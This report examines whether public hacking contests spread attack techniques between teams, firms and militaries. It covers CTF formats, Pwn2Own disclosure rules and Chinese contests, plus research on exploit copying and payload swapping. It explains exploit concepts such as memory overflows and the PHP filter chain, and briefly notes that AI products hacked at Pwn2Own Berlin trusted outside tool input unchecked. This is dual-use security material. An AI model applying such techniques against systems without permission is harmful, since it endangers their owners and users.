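# Do public hacking contests spread attack techniques between teams, companies and militaries?

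## Hacking contests and what can pass between participants

In a hacking contest, people attack computer systems with permission, for prizes, for training or in the hope of a job. The most common kind is capture the flag (CTF), in which teams break into systems the organisers have prepared and search for hidden strings of data called flags. Universities, security companies, government ministries and armed forces all run hacking contests. In *Capture the (red) flag*, a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, Cary and Benincasa (2024) counted 129 different contests in China since 2004. The largest, the police ministry's Wangding Cup, has drawn more than 35,000 people in a single year.

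People who know hacking contests well disagree about whether the attack methods shown there spread to rival teams, companies, intelligence services and armies. Trend Micro, a security company that runs one of the most famous contests, argues that these events bring dangerous flaws to light and get them repaired before attackers can use them. Cary and Benincasa stress what onlookers learn. Once others have seen a great hacker do in one step what takes an average hacker three, they can copy the shorter route. Both claims can be true, since a company can repair a flaw while the idea behind the attack keeps spreading, and much of the disagreement is about which effect is larger. Evidence is thin because intelligence services rarely disclose where they learned a method and able hackers often arrive at the same idea separately. AI agents, which are language models that run tools and commands in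 a loop to complete a task, have made the question more important. Most contestants at Trend Micro's Berlin contest in May 2026 used them to prepare their attacks, and the solved problems that contests leave behind are useful for building better agents.

### Vulnerability, exploit and technique

The programmers of an office printer that displays document titles might set aside memory for 100 characters and forget to check that each title fits. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. An attacker could send a print job with a title so long that the excess spills into neighbouring memory, where the printer keeps its record of what to do next. If the excess contains the right data, the printer starts to carry out the attacker's instructions. The print job is an exploit, meaning code or input that uses a particular vulnerability to gain access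 or control. The exploit uses a technique, a general way of attacking that is not specific to printers. The technique here is to overfill a space whose limits the program doesn't check, and so overwrite something the program relies on.

By the Atlantic Council definition, which Cary and Benincasa use, the missing check is a zero-day until the manufacturer learns of it and an n-day afterwards, whether or not anybody has installed a fix. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study of real exploits, counts a vulnerability as a zero-day until a patch is publicly released. The difference matters for contests because a manufacturer may learn of a flaw months before it has a patch ready. During those months, the flaw is an n-day by the Atlantic Council definition but still a zero-day by RAND's. The Atlantic Council definition suits the subject better because a contest changes who knows about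 a flaw well before any printer is fixed.

If the manufacturer sends out an update that checks the length of the title, the exploit stops working on printers that have the update but still works on the rest. The technique is still useful, because an attacker who has learned it can look for the same kind of mistake in another company's doorbell or router, find a different vulnerability there and write a new exploit for it.

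### Who sees whose methods, and when

In a problem-solving, or "jeopardy"-style, CTF, each team works alone on separate tasks in areas such as code-breaking and web security. Teams can see their rivals' scores during play, but participants explain their methods later, in published write-ups. Organisers often forbid earlier publication. For example, *The Fine Print*, the rules for a contest run by the software-security foundation OWASP, bars entrants from posting full solutions during the event. Published write-ups are open to anyone who can read them, including people who never entered. Cary and Benincasa found write-ups for almost every Chinese contest they examined.

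An attack-defence contest exposes methods much faster. Every team runs the same software, protects its own copy and attacks the others. To steal a flag, a team has to send its attack across the victim's network, where the victim can record it. DEF CON CTF, the most prestigious CTF, has run since 1996 at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, and its finals consist mainly of attack-defence play. Order of the Overflow (2020), which then organised the finals, wrote that teams customarily studied their own traffic, patched the hole that an attack had revealed, and replayed the recorded attack against everybody else.

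The organisers thought that players were relying too much on replay. In Order of the Overflow's *A New Order for a New Era*, they announced that at the 2018 finals they would release a service's traffic only after several teams had exploited it, and they asked players to spend less time "ripping exploits off the wire". In 2020 they let attackers choose to use a "stealth port", whose traffic the victim never saw, but each flag taken that way earned half a point instead of one. Almost all attacks in the first half of the contest went through the stealth ports. Many teams gave up half their reward to keep rivals from learning how they had got in, which is a rough measure of how much they valued secrecy. The secrecy was temporary, because the organisers later published recorded traffic, scores and most of the game database.

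SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), an account by a member of the team that finished eighth, shows what a team can take from a recording. One task was a simulated jukebox to which players uploaded malicious songs. Its opening stage required knowledge of audio modulation that the team lacked, so the players captured a rival's working exploit and replayed it unchanged. A later stage was harder to copy. The players analysed another team's attack, worked out its logic and wrote their own exploit, though they still needed a captured sound file to trigger the flaw. Every team could also inspect and copy the other teams' patches, and some teams hid backdoors in theirs to catch copyists.

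Exploit contests pay for working attacks on real, fully updated products. The leading contest is Pwn2Own, now in its nineteenth year. Trend Micro runs it through its bug-buying programme, the Zero Day Initiative. Spectators see a phone or server get hacked but learn little about how the attack worked. Under the programme's rules for October 2026, the winner must immediately give the organiser the full exploit, the recorded traffic and a paper explaining every technique in the exploit. The organiser then informs the product's maker. According to Trend Micro, makers have 90 days to issue patches before the full technical details are published, so until then only the contestant, the organiser and the maker should know how the attack works.

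Some details of the attacks become public sooner. After the Berlin contest, which produced 47 zero-days and paid out $1,298,250, Trend Micro reported that the attack on Microsoft's Edge browser had chained four logic bugs, and that the AI products hacked there had all trusted input from outside tools without checking it. Nobody could run an attack from such a description, but a competent researcher would know where to start looking. The organiser also benefited quickly, shipping nine filters to protect its own customers against the flaws by 19 May, three days after the contest closed.

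The Tianfu Cup, a Chinese exploit contest that began in 2018, aimed to become China's own Pwn2Own, according to STAR Labs (2019), a company whose researcher competed there. Its results are handled differently from Pwn2Own's. *Notice on Regulating the Promotion of Cybersecurity Competitions* (2018), a set of Chinese rules translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, requires contestants or organisers to promptly report flaws that may endanger national security to the police and to notify the maker. Nobody may publish the details without authorisation. The contest returned in January 2026 after a two-year break, reportedly under the Ministry of Public Security, and little information about it has become public, according to Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*.

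In a machine-only contest the entrants are cyber reasoning systems, programs that find, exploit or patch vulnerabilities without human help. Shapira (2026), in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, describes the model for these contests, the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven machines inspected unfamiliar software and attacked one another while their makers watched. The valuable product of such a contest is the machine itself, which is sometimes released to the public. When the AI Cyber Challenge ended in August 2025, the competitors' systems became available as open source, according to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), an announcement by DARPA, the US military research agency that ran the contest. Student contests have begun to adopt the idea. Shellphish's *The 2026 iCTF Competition* describes tasks for which entrants write and upload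 an AI agent that must find the flag on its own.

In military exercises, a red team usually attacks while several blue teams each defend a network on a cyber range, a closed simulation built for the purpose. The red team sees how every blue team defends itself, but each blue team sees only the attacks on its own network. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) covered a civilian contest with the same format, in which a red team faced ten blue teams of students and one of up to 32 AI agents from Anthropic. The AI team came seventh of the eleven.

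The operator of a range can see everything that happens on it. Cary and Benincasa point out that ranges store a record of how attackers and defenders behaved, which security services could study later. They point to Integrity Tech, which supplied the range for at least 26 of China's recurring CTFs, including the Chinese army's Qiang Wang Cup. In September 2024, the FBI announced that it had seized a network of hijacked devices that the company ran. Cary and Benincasa acknowledge that it is unclear how much the contest data helped the company's operations.

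The organiser of a military or state exercise decides what the public learns afterwards, which can be nothing. China's Zhujian Cup, which a university with defence ties first hosted at the end of 2023, left no write-ups or social media posts. Students had to pass a political background check and promise to delete the data they acquired and any backdoors they had placed on the target. Organisers would have no reason to ask for that promise on an ordinary cyber range, and Cary and Benincasa suspect that the target was real, though they acknowledge that they have no conclusive proof.

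### Six things that can pass, and how long each lasts

A contest can pass on a vulnerability, an exploit, a technique, a tool, a skilled person or its own design. These stay useful for very different lengths of time.

A vulnerability can keep its value for years if its finders stay quiet. In RAND's 2017 data, zero-days went an average of 6.9 years between private discovery and public disclosure. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, disputed this in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, saying the average was closer to one year and the range was one month to three years. Both averages are too long for a flaw shown at Pwn2Own, because the product's maker is told about it immediately.

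Even so, n-days keep some value after disclosure, because many owners update late. Joos (2026), citing the firm VulnCheck, reports that the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first confirmed attack was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days a year earlier. That median appears to cover only the flaws that attackers used, of which VulnCheck logged 495, according to The Next Web. Most vulnerabilities never have a confirmed attack.

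An exploit stops working once the vulnerability it depends on is fixed, and often sooner, because a small change in the product can break it. At an attack-defence contest, it may be useful for only a few hours, until the other teams patch the vulnerability.

Techniques last far longer. In Berlin in 2026, contestants broke into Microsoft's Exchange and SharePoint servers through what Trend Micro called well-understood classes of vulnerability. Makers can make a technique less effective by building general protections into their products, such as shuffling the layout of memory so that attackers cannot predict where anything is. But that takes years of work across an industry, and the Zero Day Initiative assumes in its rules that a good contestant will get past such protections anyway.

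The DEF CON team in the SRLabs account read its traffic with tulip, an open-source program for attack-defence contests. Any team can download it, but such programs stay useful only while somebody maintains them.

A skilled person may work for decades, bringing techniques, judgement and friends to each new job. Successful Chinese contestants have joined the research laboratories of large technology companies or founded firms that sell to government agencies. Cary and Benincasa note that a hacker who is stuck on a target may know someone from contests who has the right tool.

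Contest designs can last longer than any of these. The student contest iCTF, for example, dates from 2001. After a Chinese team won at Pwn2Own in 2014, organisers in China modelled a contest on it, and Chinese institutions later copied the Cyber Grand Challenge too. A borrowed design gives the borrower a way to train and find people who can attack, though the design itself contains no attacks.

### Four checks on a claimed transfer

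The longest-lasting things on this list are also the hardest to trace, because a technique looks much the same whoever taught it and lacks the quirks that let an investigator recognise a particular exploit elsewhere. Any claim that something passed from a contest to a later attacker therefore needs testing for access, timing, technical match and rival explanations.

The replayed jukebox exploit does well on all of them. The team recorded the attack on its own network and then sent it on unchanged, and according to the player, nobody on the team knew enough about audio to have built one quickly. Few cases outside contests are this well documented.

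Whether a technique could have passed to a receiver depends partly on how much of it the receiver could see. Audience members at Pwn2Own see very little. People who receive the whitepaper see the whole method, as may officials in China's police ministry, given the 2018 reporting rule. It also matters whether the receiver could have seen the method in time or only in a later archive.

For a contest to have contributed to an attack, the attack must come after the contest, while what was transferred was still worth using. That timing alone proves little. In *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (2026), the organiser, Zero Day Initiative, acknowledged that attackers went on to exploit SharePoint flaws that a contestant had shown at Pwn2Own in 2025. A leak would produce that order of events, but so would attackers studying the patch or finding the flaws themselves.

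If two attacks reach the same flaw by the same unusual sequence of steps, that is good evidence that the technique passed from one group to another. Two attacks that share only a general class are almost no evidence, because every competent group knows the classes. This is why accounts such as Insurance Journal (2025) still mention a resemblance that Google reported in 2019 between a flaw from the first Tianfu Cup and a hacking campaign against Uyghurs.

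When two groups use the same technique after a contest, they may have discovered it independently or learned it through another channel. Pwn2Own's organisers call an entry a "collision" if it relies on a bug somebody had already reported. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists one from the final day, when a contestant broke Red Hat Linux with two bugs, one of which was already known. RAND's research suggests that such rediscovery is uncommon, with outsiders finding about 5.7 percent of a stockpile of zero-days within a year. But that estimate dates from 2017, before AI agents. Joos reports that VulnCheck traced 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026. If many groups now use similar tools on the same software, coincidence is a more plausible explanation than it was then.

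Players can also learn techniques from published research. The later stage of the DEF CON jukebox task used a 2018 paper's finding that certain sounds can make a hard disk stop reading and writing. A player who had read the paper could have worked out the trigger without looking at a rival's traffic.

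## Three views of what contests do to attack capability

The DEF CON players who replayed a rival's jukebox attack got past one stage of a game, but it is less clear that they, or anyone who later hires them, became better at breaking into real systems. Cary and Benincasa think contests do make attackers better. Contest organisers and many security teachers think open contests help defenders more than attackers. Max Smeets and Rebecca Slayton, two scholars of military cyber operations, argue that attackers mostly lack staff, organisation and infrastructure, and if they are right, contests add little to attack capability.

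### Learning by watching a better attacker

Cary and Benincasa argue that players can learn better attacks from a contest even when nobody finds a new vulnerability. CTFs in which players hunt for flaws usually contain n-days, which are flaws that are already known. Suppose two teams know of such a flaw in a mail server. One team uses it to get a foothold, steals a password, and takes over the server with that password. The other team has worked out how to use the flaw to take over the server directly. Anyone who sees the direct route can then use it, although the contest has turned up no new flaw for the maker to repair. Cary and Benincasa call this kind of learning "just as impactful" as the zero-day demonstrations that win large prizes, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

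Security services, like rival players, can watch how contestants attack common targets and improve their own methods. Cary and Benincasa list this among the advantages to China of keeping its best hackers at home.

They also argue that friendships made at contests spread knowledge and tools. Staff from different hospitals who know one another through a healthcare contest can warn each other when an attack spreads through their sector, and a hacker who is stuck can borrow a contest friend's tool. The claim is plausible but very hard to check, because the borrowed tool may never have appeared in any contest, so the transfer would leave nothing in write-ups or recorded traffic.

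Contests between automated hacking systems may have a similar effect. In *Robot Hacking Games*, Schneier (2022) wrote that China's contests of this kind encourage teams to collaborate as well as compete, and he presumed that this speeds up the field. He only partly supports this view, because he also expected the technology to help defenders more, at least in the short term.

Benincasa's own earlier research gives a reason to doubt that people learn by watching. Uren (2024), in *How China's Cyber Ecosystem Feeds Off Its Superstar Hackers*, summarises Benincasa's finding that China's discovery of vulnerabilities depends heavily on a few people. One of them, Yuki Chen, was responsible for 68 percent of the vulnerabilities that his team at the security firm Qihoo 360 reported to Microsoft. When Chen moved to another company in 2020, his old team's reports fell significantly and his new employer's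 surged. Chen's colleagues could see his methods more closely than any contest audience could, but they evidently couldn't replace him.

This is good evidence that the ability to find new flaws does not spread easily from one person to another. It is weaker evidence against Cary and Benincasa's claim that an average hacker can copy a good method of exploiting a flaw that somebody else found. They think China's many national contests are wasteful, but they do not want fewer contests, and they urge Western countries to keep their own strong.

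### Why open contests might help defenders more

Pwn2Own may also bring a longer-lasting benefit than the repair of individual flaws, by pressing vendors to build general protections. Dustin Childs and Brian Gorenc, who work on the contest, told the podcast Darknet Diaries they had heard from Microsoft that its security staff could use Pwn2Own results to argue to their managers for protections they already wanted to build. One year the organisers left out Firefox because it had made no significant security improvements, and its chief executive tweeted "Ouch". If this pressure works, one demonstration can weaken a whole attack technique instead of just removing a single vulnerability, as a patch does.

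Contests also compete with buyers who would keep a flaw secret. The two hackers who won Pwn2Own's top title in November 2020 told the podcast that they could have made far more money on the grey market but wanted the respect of their peers. The flaws they demonstrated went to the products' makers instead. Vupen, however, won prizes at Pwn2Own several times while making its living by selling vulnerabilities to law enforcement. The podcast's host wondered whether the company had so many zero-days that it could spare some.

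The benefit to defenders depends on makers issuing patches. The organiser, Trend Micro (2024), complained that makers were increasingly failing to respond to disclosures in time, and it repeated the complaint two years later, according to News in the Channel's *TrendAI™ Zero Day Initiative™: Ethical Hackers earn over $1.2 million*. After the Berlin contest, Trend Micro added that the time between disclosure and exploitation was getting shorter. The company sells protection for that period, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem, but its filters don't protect people who aren't customers.

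A deadline can push a reluctant software maker to fix a flaw. Childs recalled that Foxit, which makes software for reading PDF files, refused to fix a flaw that the Zero Day Initiative had bought outside the contest. The initiative published the flaw, and Foxit changed its mind the same afternoon. The patch was ready a week later, but until then attackers could read about the unpatched flaw.

DARPA had a larger ambition for the Cyber Grand Challenge, its machine-only contest of 2016. DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, wanted systems that could find and fix vulnerabilities "at machine speed" (DARPA, 2016). Mike Walker, who ran the contest, was confident it would "speed the day" when attackers lose their inherent advantage, according to another DARPA release. Attackers have that advantage because they need only one flaw that the defenders have missed. A defender who could repair flaws as fast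 as machines found them would take much of it away.

The contest's design limited what could leak. The machines ran on a platform that DARPA built to be incompatible with all other software, so an exploit from the contest would not work anywhere else. According to the US Department of Defense's *DARPA* article on the event, Walker also stressed that the bugs were simpler than real ones and that the prototypes needed a huge amount of engineering before they could guard a working network.

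According to Pellerin (2016), DARPA planned to keep all the software written by the machines in its Cyber Grand Challenge permanently on a public server. Walker reasoned that the US military would benefit from open technology "along with everyone else" because it buys the same commercial software as other people. "Everyone else" includes rival militaries and CTF players, whose games mostly reward attack. Legitimate Business Syndicate, a group of CTF organisers, forecast in *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) that such machines would "drastically change how CTF games are played".

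DARPA bet that defenders would gain more than attackers from shared tools, and it made the same bet with the later AI Cyber Challenge. Woeste explains in *Hack to the Future* that DARPA ran the contest to speed up the development of open tools for finding and fixing bugs in open-source software, whose maintainers rarely have much money.

Security teachers argue instead that most of their students will never attack anyone. Lloyd (2026), in *Teaching Students Cybersecurity Attack Methods*, puts the share who work in red teams at about 10 percent and says the rest still need to learn how to attack a network. David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon professor whose company won the Cyber Grand Challenge, made a similar point in *5 minutes with Dr. David Brumley* (Henriquez, 2020), advising against defence-only contests because nobody would train a football team only to stop goals.

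Brumley helped design picoCTF, a school contest that Chapman, Burket and Brumley describe as focused primarily on offence. About 2,000 teams entered the first edition, and 40 high schools have adapted its material for their courses. Hanan Hibshi, who later oversaw the contest for the university, said one of its main goals was to ease the shortage of security workers (Kronk, 2021, *picoCTF, the Largest K-12 Online Hacking Competition, Kicks Off Today*). Kronk asked whether parents should worry that the National Security Agency had provided start-up money and that the US defence department recruited from the university. Hibshi answered that sponsors had no direct involvement with the players.

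Some students do misuse what they learn. *Teaching Offensive Lab Skills*, a study based on surveys and logs of students' malicious activity, found a potentially high risk of illegal use, though it still recommends teaching both attack and defence. Lloyd's 10 percent also describes what people are paid to do, and people paid to defend networks could attack them if they changed employers. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a short Belfer Center paper for policymakers, Slayton argues that attack and defence need very similar skills, and concludes that a state can stay ready to attack while concentrating on defence. A contest could therefore raise a country's attack capability even if every contestant took a defensive job.

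Closed contests carry risks too, because makers cannot fix flaws they never hear about. A writer for The Conversation considers contests useful when winners share their methods with the makers, but calls exclusive national contests dangerous, especially in countries that require citizens to cooperate with government demands.

### Organisation as the bottleneck

More than 40 states have publicly set up some kind of military cyber command, yet relatively few have carried out attacks. Max Smeets wrote the book *No Shortcuts* to explain why. His essay based on the book, *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (2022), lists five things a cyber force needs: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and an organisational structure. He puts people first, including linguists, lawyers and strategists as well as hackers. In the Hear This Idea interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*,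 he called exploits "perhaps the least important component".

His essay quotes Rob Joyce, who then led the National Security Agency's hacking unit, as saying that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. Known flaws are often enough. When Russian hackers cut the power in parts of Ukraine in December 2016, they used a known vulnerability to get around a substation's protective systems.

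Smeets compares two thefts of a handbag from a car. A thief who finds a parked car on a dark street needs only a hammer. A thief who has to take the bag from a particular moving car at two in the afternoon needs to know where the car will be and how to get close to it. CTFs teach many ways to break the window, but a force that wants a specific effect at a specific time also has to map its target, test its tools on a realistic copy and stay unnoticed until the right moment. Smeets says that many European militaries rehearse on cyber ranges costing a few million, while the US Army is investing a billion in one.

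In her Belfer Center paper *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) analyses the costs and benefits of Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel are believed to have used to sabotage Iran's nuclear centrifuges. She concludes that the operation probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and set the nuclear programme back by less than three months. Intelligence was the main expense. Engineers pass on much of what an attacker must know about an industrial plant without writing it down, so no contest write-up could supply it.

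Smeets and Slayton wrote about states, not hacking contests, so their conclusions apply to contests only by extension. Smeets comes closest to discussing contests when he says that a country's ranking in international training exercises means "very little" to him as a sign of strength.

Attack techniques also spread outside contests. In 2017 a team from the technology company Tencent reported a bug to Google days before Pwn2Own, which spoiled the entry of its rival, Qihoo 360. Gorenc told Darknet Diaries that rival teams had begun studying how each other's researchers found bugs. The podcast's host thinks Tencent learned Qihoo 360's approach from a conference talk. Governments with money can also buy exploits, and the host believes the United Arab Emirates bought its iPhone-hacking tool, Karma. Leaks can pass on even more knowledge. In 2017 North Korean and Russian hackers used tools leaked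 from US intelligence in WannaCry and NotPetya, two attacks that spread around the world.

Those two attacks are also a problem for Smeets's argument. He accepts that the damage would probably have been limited without the leaked tools, so exploits mattered a great deal in those cases. He answers that other attackers have caused serious disruption without any zero-day. He also says that untargeted attacks are easy for someone who doesn't care about timing or exact effect, and that one hacking course is enough preparation. If he is right, the shortage of organisation mainly limits precise operations. Cruder attacks require only a little training, which contests offer to anyone who enters.

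Reviewers have questioned other parts of the case. Brandon Valeriano, discussing Slayton's article for ISSF, a forum on international security, thought that Stuxnet was probably an outlier, though he agreed that research should focus on the talent of security professionals. In Lawfare, a reviewer of Smeets's book observed that states are already very well organised for some kinds of espionage and may lag mainly in military doctrine. An intelligence service that well organised could use a contest method immediately.

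The most serious objection to the claim that contests add little is that contests train people, and Smeets considers people the most important part of attack capability. He says that some of the best hackers learned by having fun when they were young and by going to hacker camps, and that militaries find it hard to turn this into a curriculum. Contests may therefore help supply what he thinks is scarcest. He would presumably answer that a command still has to keep such people and give them real work, which is difficult if the law forbids it to operate in peacetime. He also warns that unused skills fade.

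AI could ease the bottleneck by doing some of the skilled work. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, predicts that defenders will gain more from automation than attackers because attack depends on creative deception. *AI in Cyber Conflict*, by the same author for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, argues that AI makes attacks more efficient but not more effective. Smeets is less sure, and says cyber commands' operations would be "qualitatively different" if they frequently used AI that could do a mid-level engineer's work.

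### Six questions that divide the views

The three views can all be true at once, because a contest could train attackers and get flaws repaired and still matter less than a government's budget. But they lead to different expectations about what happens after a contest.

| Question | If contests spread attack capability | If open contests help defenders more | If contests add little |
|---|---|---|---|
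| Do rival teams reuse what they see? | Methods reappear in later contests and on other products, and weaker teams catch up. | Methods reappear, but work less often as makers and defenders respond. | The same few people keep winning, and others could have learned the methods from blogs or talks. |
| Do contest exploits reach states? | They turn up in state operations, especially where officials can watch or receive reports. | They come mainly from contests that keep makers in the dark, or work only on systems without the patch. | A few may arrive, but the operations would have gone ahead by other means. |
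| What happens when a country copies a contest design? | It gains people and tools for attack. | It gains mostly defenders and safer software, provided that the copy is open. | The result depends on its money, staff and institutions. |
| What do militaries and companies gain? | Better attack methods, and recruits and contacts who help in real operations. | Mostly people and practice for defence. | Little, unless they can keep skilled staff and give them real work. |
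| What is the effect on AI? | Contests and their records speed up systems that attack. | The same systems find and repair flaws, and defenders gain more from them. | AI improves at about the same pace anyway, and contests mainly show how far it has got. |
| What does secrecy do? | It slows learning by outsiders and gives insiders an advantage. | It harms defenders, because makers don't hear about flaws. | It changes little, because the knowledge is available elsewhere. |

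Copying during a game fits all three views, since nobody doubts that players replay attacks they have recorded. A method that reappears months later, in another contest or against a real product, is more useful for deciding between them, particularly if it no longer works on systems whose owners have responded to it.

Proof that an exploit from a contest had reached an intelligence service would undermine the claim that contests add little only if the service could not easily have broken in another way. For it to count against open contests, the exploit would also have to come from an open contest and still work after the product's maker had had a fair chance to fix the flaw.

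The effect of contests on AI is harder to isolate because AI systems improve for many reasons. Better performance at contests would fit all three views. The view that contests spread attack capability would gain support if a system trained on contest records attacked unfamiliar software better than a similar system trained without them. The organisers would still have a good case for holding contests if that system helped its users repair software faster than others could exploit it.

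The views conflict most directly over secrecy. Organisers want makers to learn the details of a flaw quickly and the public to learn them later. If Cary and Benincasa are right, a government gains an advantage when it can watch a contest that outsiders cannot. According to The Conversation, the Chinese billionaire Zhou Hongyi wanted the country's hackers to "stay in China" because their work had strategic value. His position fits either view, because a hacker who competes abroad gives foreign makers the chance to repair a flaw and also shows foreigners how to attack.

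## Whether teams reuse the methods they see in open contests

In an attack-defence contest, a team that has just lost a flag usually has a recording of the network traffic from the attack. An analysis tool sorts the traffic by the connections rivals opened, and players look for those in which a flag left their machine. Whatever the rival sent just before that was probably a working exploit. Since every team defends the same software, the players can replay the exploit against other teams, as well as use it to work out which flaw to patch.

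The team that found the flaw therefore has a reason to delay using it. Each attack wins a flag, but it may also give the victim an exploit that works on every other team, including the attacker if it hasn't patched its own copy.

### Copying at DEF CON in 2013

In *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises* (2015), Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues measured how often teams at the 2013 DEF CON finals used the same attacks. They wanted to test whether a program could identify who was behind an attack. The DEF CON recordings identify the sender of each attack, which researchers rarely know for real attacks.

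The researchers extracted about 10 million attacks by 20 teams and computed a fingerprint of the data sent in each, so that they could identify attacks that sent the same data. In just under 35 percent of the distinct attacks, several teams had sent the same data to the same victim. These attacks made up a much larger share of the traffic because teams used successful exploits repeatedly. Repeats by teams that had not been the first to use an attack on a given victim accounted for almost 90 percent of the total.

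The 35 percent is only a rough measure of copying. Two teams might have sent the same data because they used the same tool or were cooperating. The researchers also appear to have counted everything a team sent to a contest service as an attack, whether or not it captured a flag, so some matches may be trivial messages. But a team that changed a single character of a captured exploit would have produced a new fingerprint and looked original. The DEF CON players who rewrote a rival's jukebox attack in 2025 would not have been counted as copying. *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (2016) gives the same percentage, but it is a follow-up that uses the same recordings, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure.

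Copying also made it hard to tell who had attacked. The researchers' best standard method identified the correct team 37 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for guessing, and most of its mistakes involved shared attacks. Removing some of the copies from its training data raised its accuracy to only 42 percent. Investigators outside contests face the same problem when they use an exploit to link an attack to a group, since the group may have taken the exploit from someone else.

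### Adapting a captured exploit

A captured exploit isn't always useful without changes. One part takes control of the program, and another, the payload, contains the instructions the program then carries out. The payload does what the original attacker wanted, which may not be what the person copying it wants. Replacing the payload by hand takes skill, because the boundary between the two parts is often unclear and a payload of a different length may not fit.

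*Your Exploit is Mine* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) presented ShellSwap, a system that automatically replaces the payload in a captured exploit. ShellSwap runs the exploit in isolation and records each step until the exploit takes control. It uses this record to identify which parts of the input must stay unchanged, then rearranges the new payload to fit into the rest. If that fails, it searches for a slightly different route through the program that still reaches the flaw.

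The researchers tested ShellSwap on 11 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge. They combined 20 exploits with five new payloads, four of which came from teams in that contest's final. ShellSwap produced a working exploit for 88 of the 100 combinations, compared with 31 for an earlier method. In 57 of the 88 successes, rearranging the payload was enough, which took about 20 seconds on average. The other 31 successes took more than two and a half hours each on average, about a quarter of the length of the contest's final.

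Bao and her co-authors concluded that even someone who understands little about vulnerabilities could adapt an exploit in this way. Their result supports this for simple programs, but adapting exploits for real software is harder. The contest's operating system offered programs only seven basic services, whereas Linux offers more than 300 (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, *Mechanical Phish*, 2018). ShellSwap also couldn't handle exploits that must first find where things are in memory, a common step in attacks on modern software.

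### When it pays to hold an exploit back

*How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) uses game theory to study what a player should do with a new flaw when others may copy the attack. Two players run the same vulnerable software and move in rounds, and whatever one gains, the other loses. A player who knows of the flaw can attack, keep it secret, or disclose it together with a patch. A victim has some chance of capturing the exploit and using it in the next round.

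In one of their examples, the player likely to find the flaw first gains 2 points from each round of attacking. The rival would gain 20, and has a 90 percent chance of capturing any exploit used against it. If the first player attacks once and the rival strikes back once, the expected result for the first player is:

2 − (0.9 × 20) = −16 points

The attack would pay only if the chance of capture were below 10 percent, because 10 percent of 20 is 2.

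Keeping the flaw secret leads to a much smaller loss, but the rival still has a 1 percent chance of finding it independently in each round. That means an expected loss of about 0.2 points at first, and after ten rounds the rival has nearly a 10 percent chance of having found the flaw. Disclosure is better still, because the rival needs 20 rounds to turn the patch into an exploit, and by then the first player has patched everything. In their full calculation, which covers many rounds, the researchers also found that both players should disclose the flaw and neither should attack.

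Earlier models had implied that at least one player would always attack. When Bao and her co-authors set the chance of an attack being captured to zero, both players attacked as soon as they could. A player also did better by attacking if its rival patched slowly, because some of the rival's machines would still be vulnerable after its own were safe. Copying therefore deters attacks only when both sides can patch quickly.

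The researchers applied the model to Shellphish, the team that came third in the Cyber Grand Challenge. Its machine had attacked and patched as soon as it could. In a simulation, a more strategic version scored 268,543 points instead of 254,452, enough for second place and another $250,000. But the simulation assumed the other teams would not have reacted. Some of the changes also withdrew patches that had lowered the team's score, so the result doesn't show how much Shellphish lost by revealing its exploits.

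Tiffany Bao, the lead author, later helped run DEF CON CTF, starting in 2018, as a member of Order of the Overflow, the group that introduced the stealth ports. According to *How Shall We Play a Game?*, an SoS-VO page about one of her talks, her work on vulnerability strategies won a National Security Agency prize for the year's best scientific paper on cybersecurity. The prize shows that an intelligence agency was interested in research that drew on contests, but not that it used the results.

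### How methods leave a contest

Once a contest ends, players can explain their attacks without losing points, and may gain a reputation by doing so. Their write-ups can carry a method from one contest to the next. For example, *Solution to WMCTF2020's Make PHP Great Again 2.0* mentions "the obvious way" to attack a certain kind of program written in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Only two years earlier, that method had been the intended answer to a problem at another contest, HITCON. The method was based on a 2016 bug report, so HITCON had helped to make an existing idea familiar.

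Professional security auditors take part in this exchange too. Two from the consultancy Wavestone played in a contest in Toulon and then explained one of its PHP problems on the company's website, in *Barb’hack 2022*. Such auditors look for weaknesses in their clients' systems, using methods that can also help an attacker.

Methods also spread through people and tools. The team Shellphish grew out of a laboratory at the University of California at Santa Barbara. By 2018, the people who had built its machine for the Cyber Grand Challenge included staff at two other universities and a payments company, as well as three independent researchers. While preparing for the contest, the team greatly improved angr, its program for analysing software. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that laboratories and companies around the world now benefit from the improvements, but they developed angr themselves,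 and they don't say whether its users attack software or defend it.

### From a contest problem to real websites

The PHP filter chain is a well-documented case of a contest method that people later used on real software. Some PHP programs let a visitor influence which file they load. An attacker could take over the server by making such a program load a file of hostile code, but would normally have to get that file onto the server first. Players at the 2021 hxp CTF had to take over a program of this kind, which the organisers had protected against the solutions they knew.

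A player called loknop didn't solve the problem during the contest but published a new solution afterwards, in *Solving "includer's revenge" from hxp ctf 2021 without controlling any files*. PHP can convert a file's character set as it loads the file, for example from a Western alphabet to a Korean one, and some conversions add or change characters. loknop found that a long chain of conversions could build hostile code out of a harmless file already on the server, so the attacker didn't need to upload anything.

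loknop combined two older ideas into something much more powerful. During the contest, loknop had read a 2018 blog post by a hacker called gynvael, who had used a single conversion to get past a check in an earlier contest. The chain also needed a PHP decoder that ignores characters it doesn't recognise, which loknop had seen in the solution to another hxp problem. *hxp CTF 2021*, a Chinese-language write-up that credits loknop, traces this second idea to a Chinese article from 2016.

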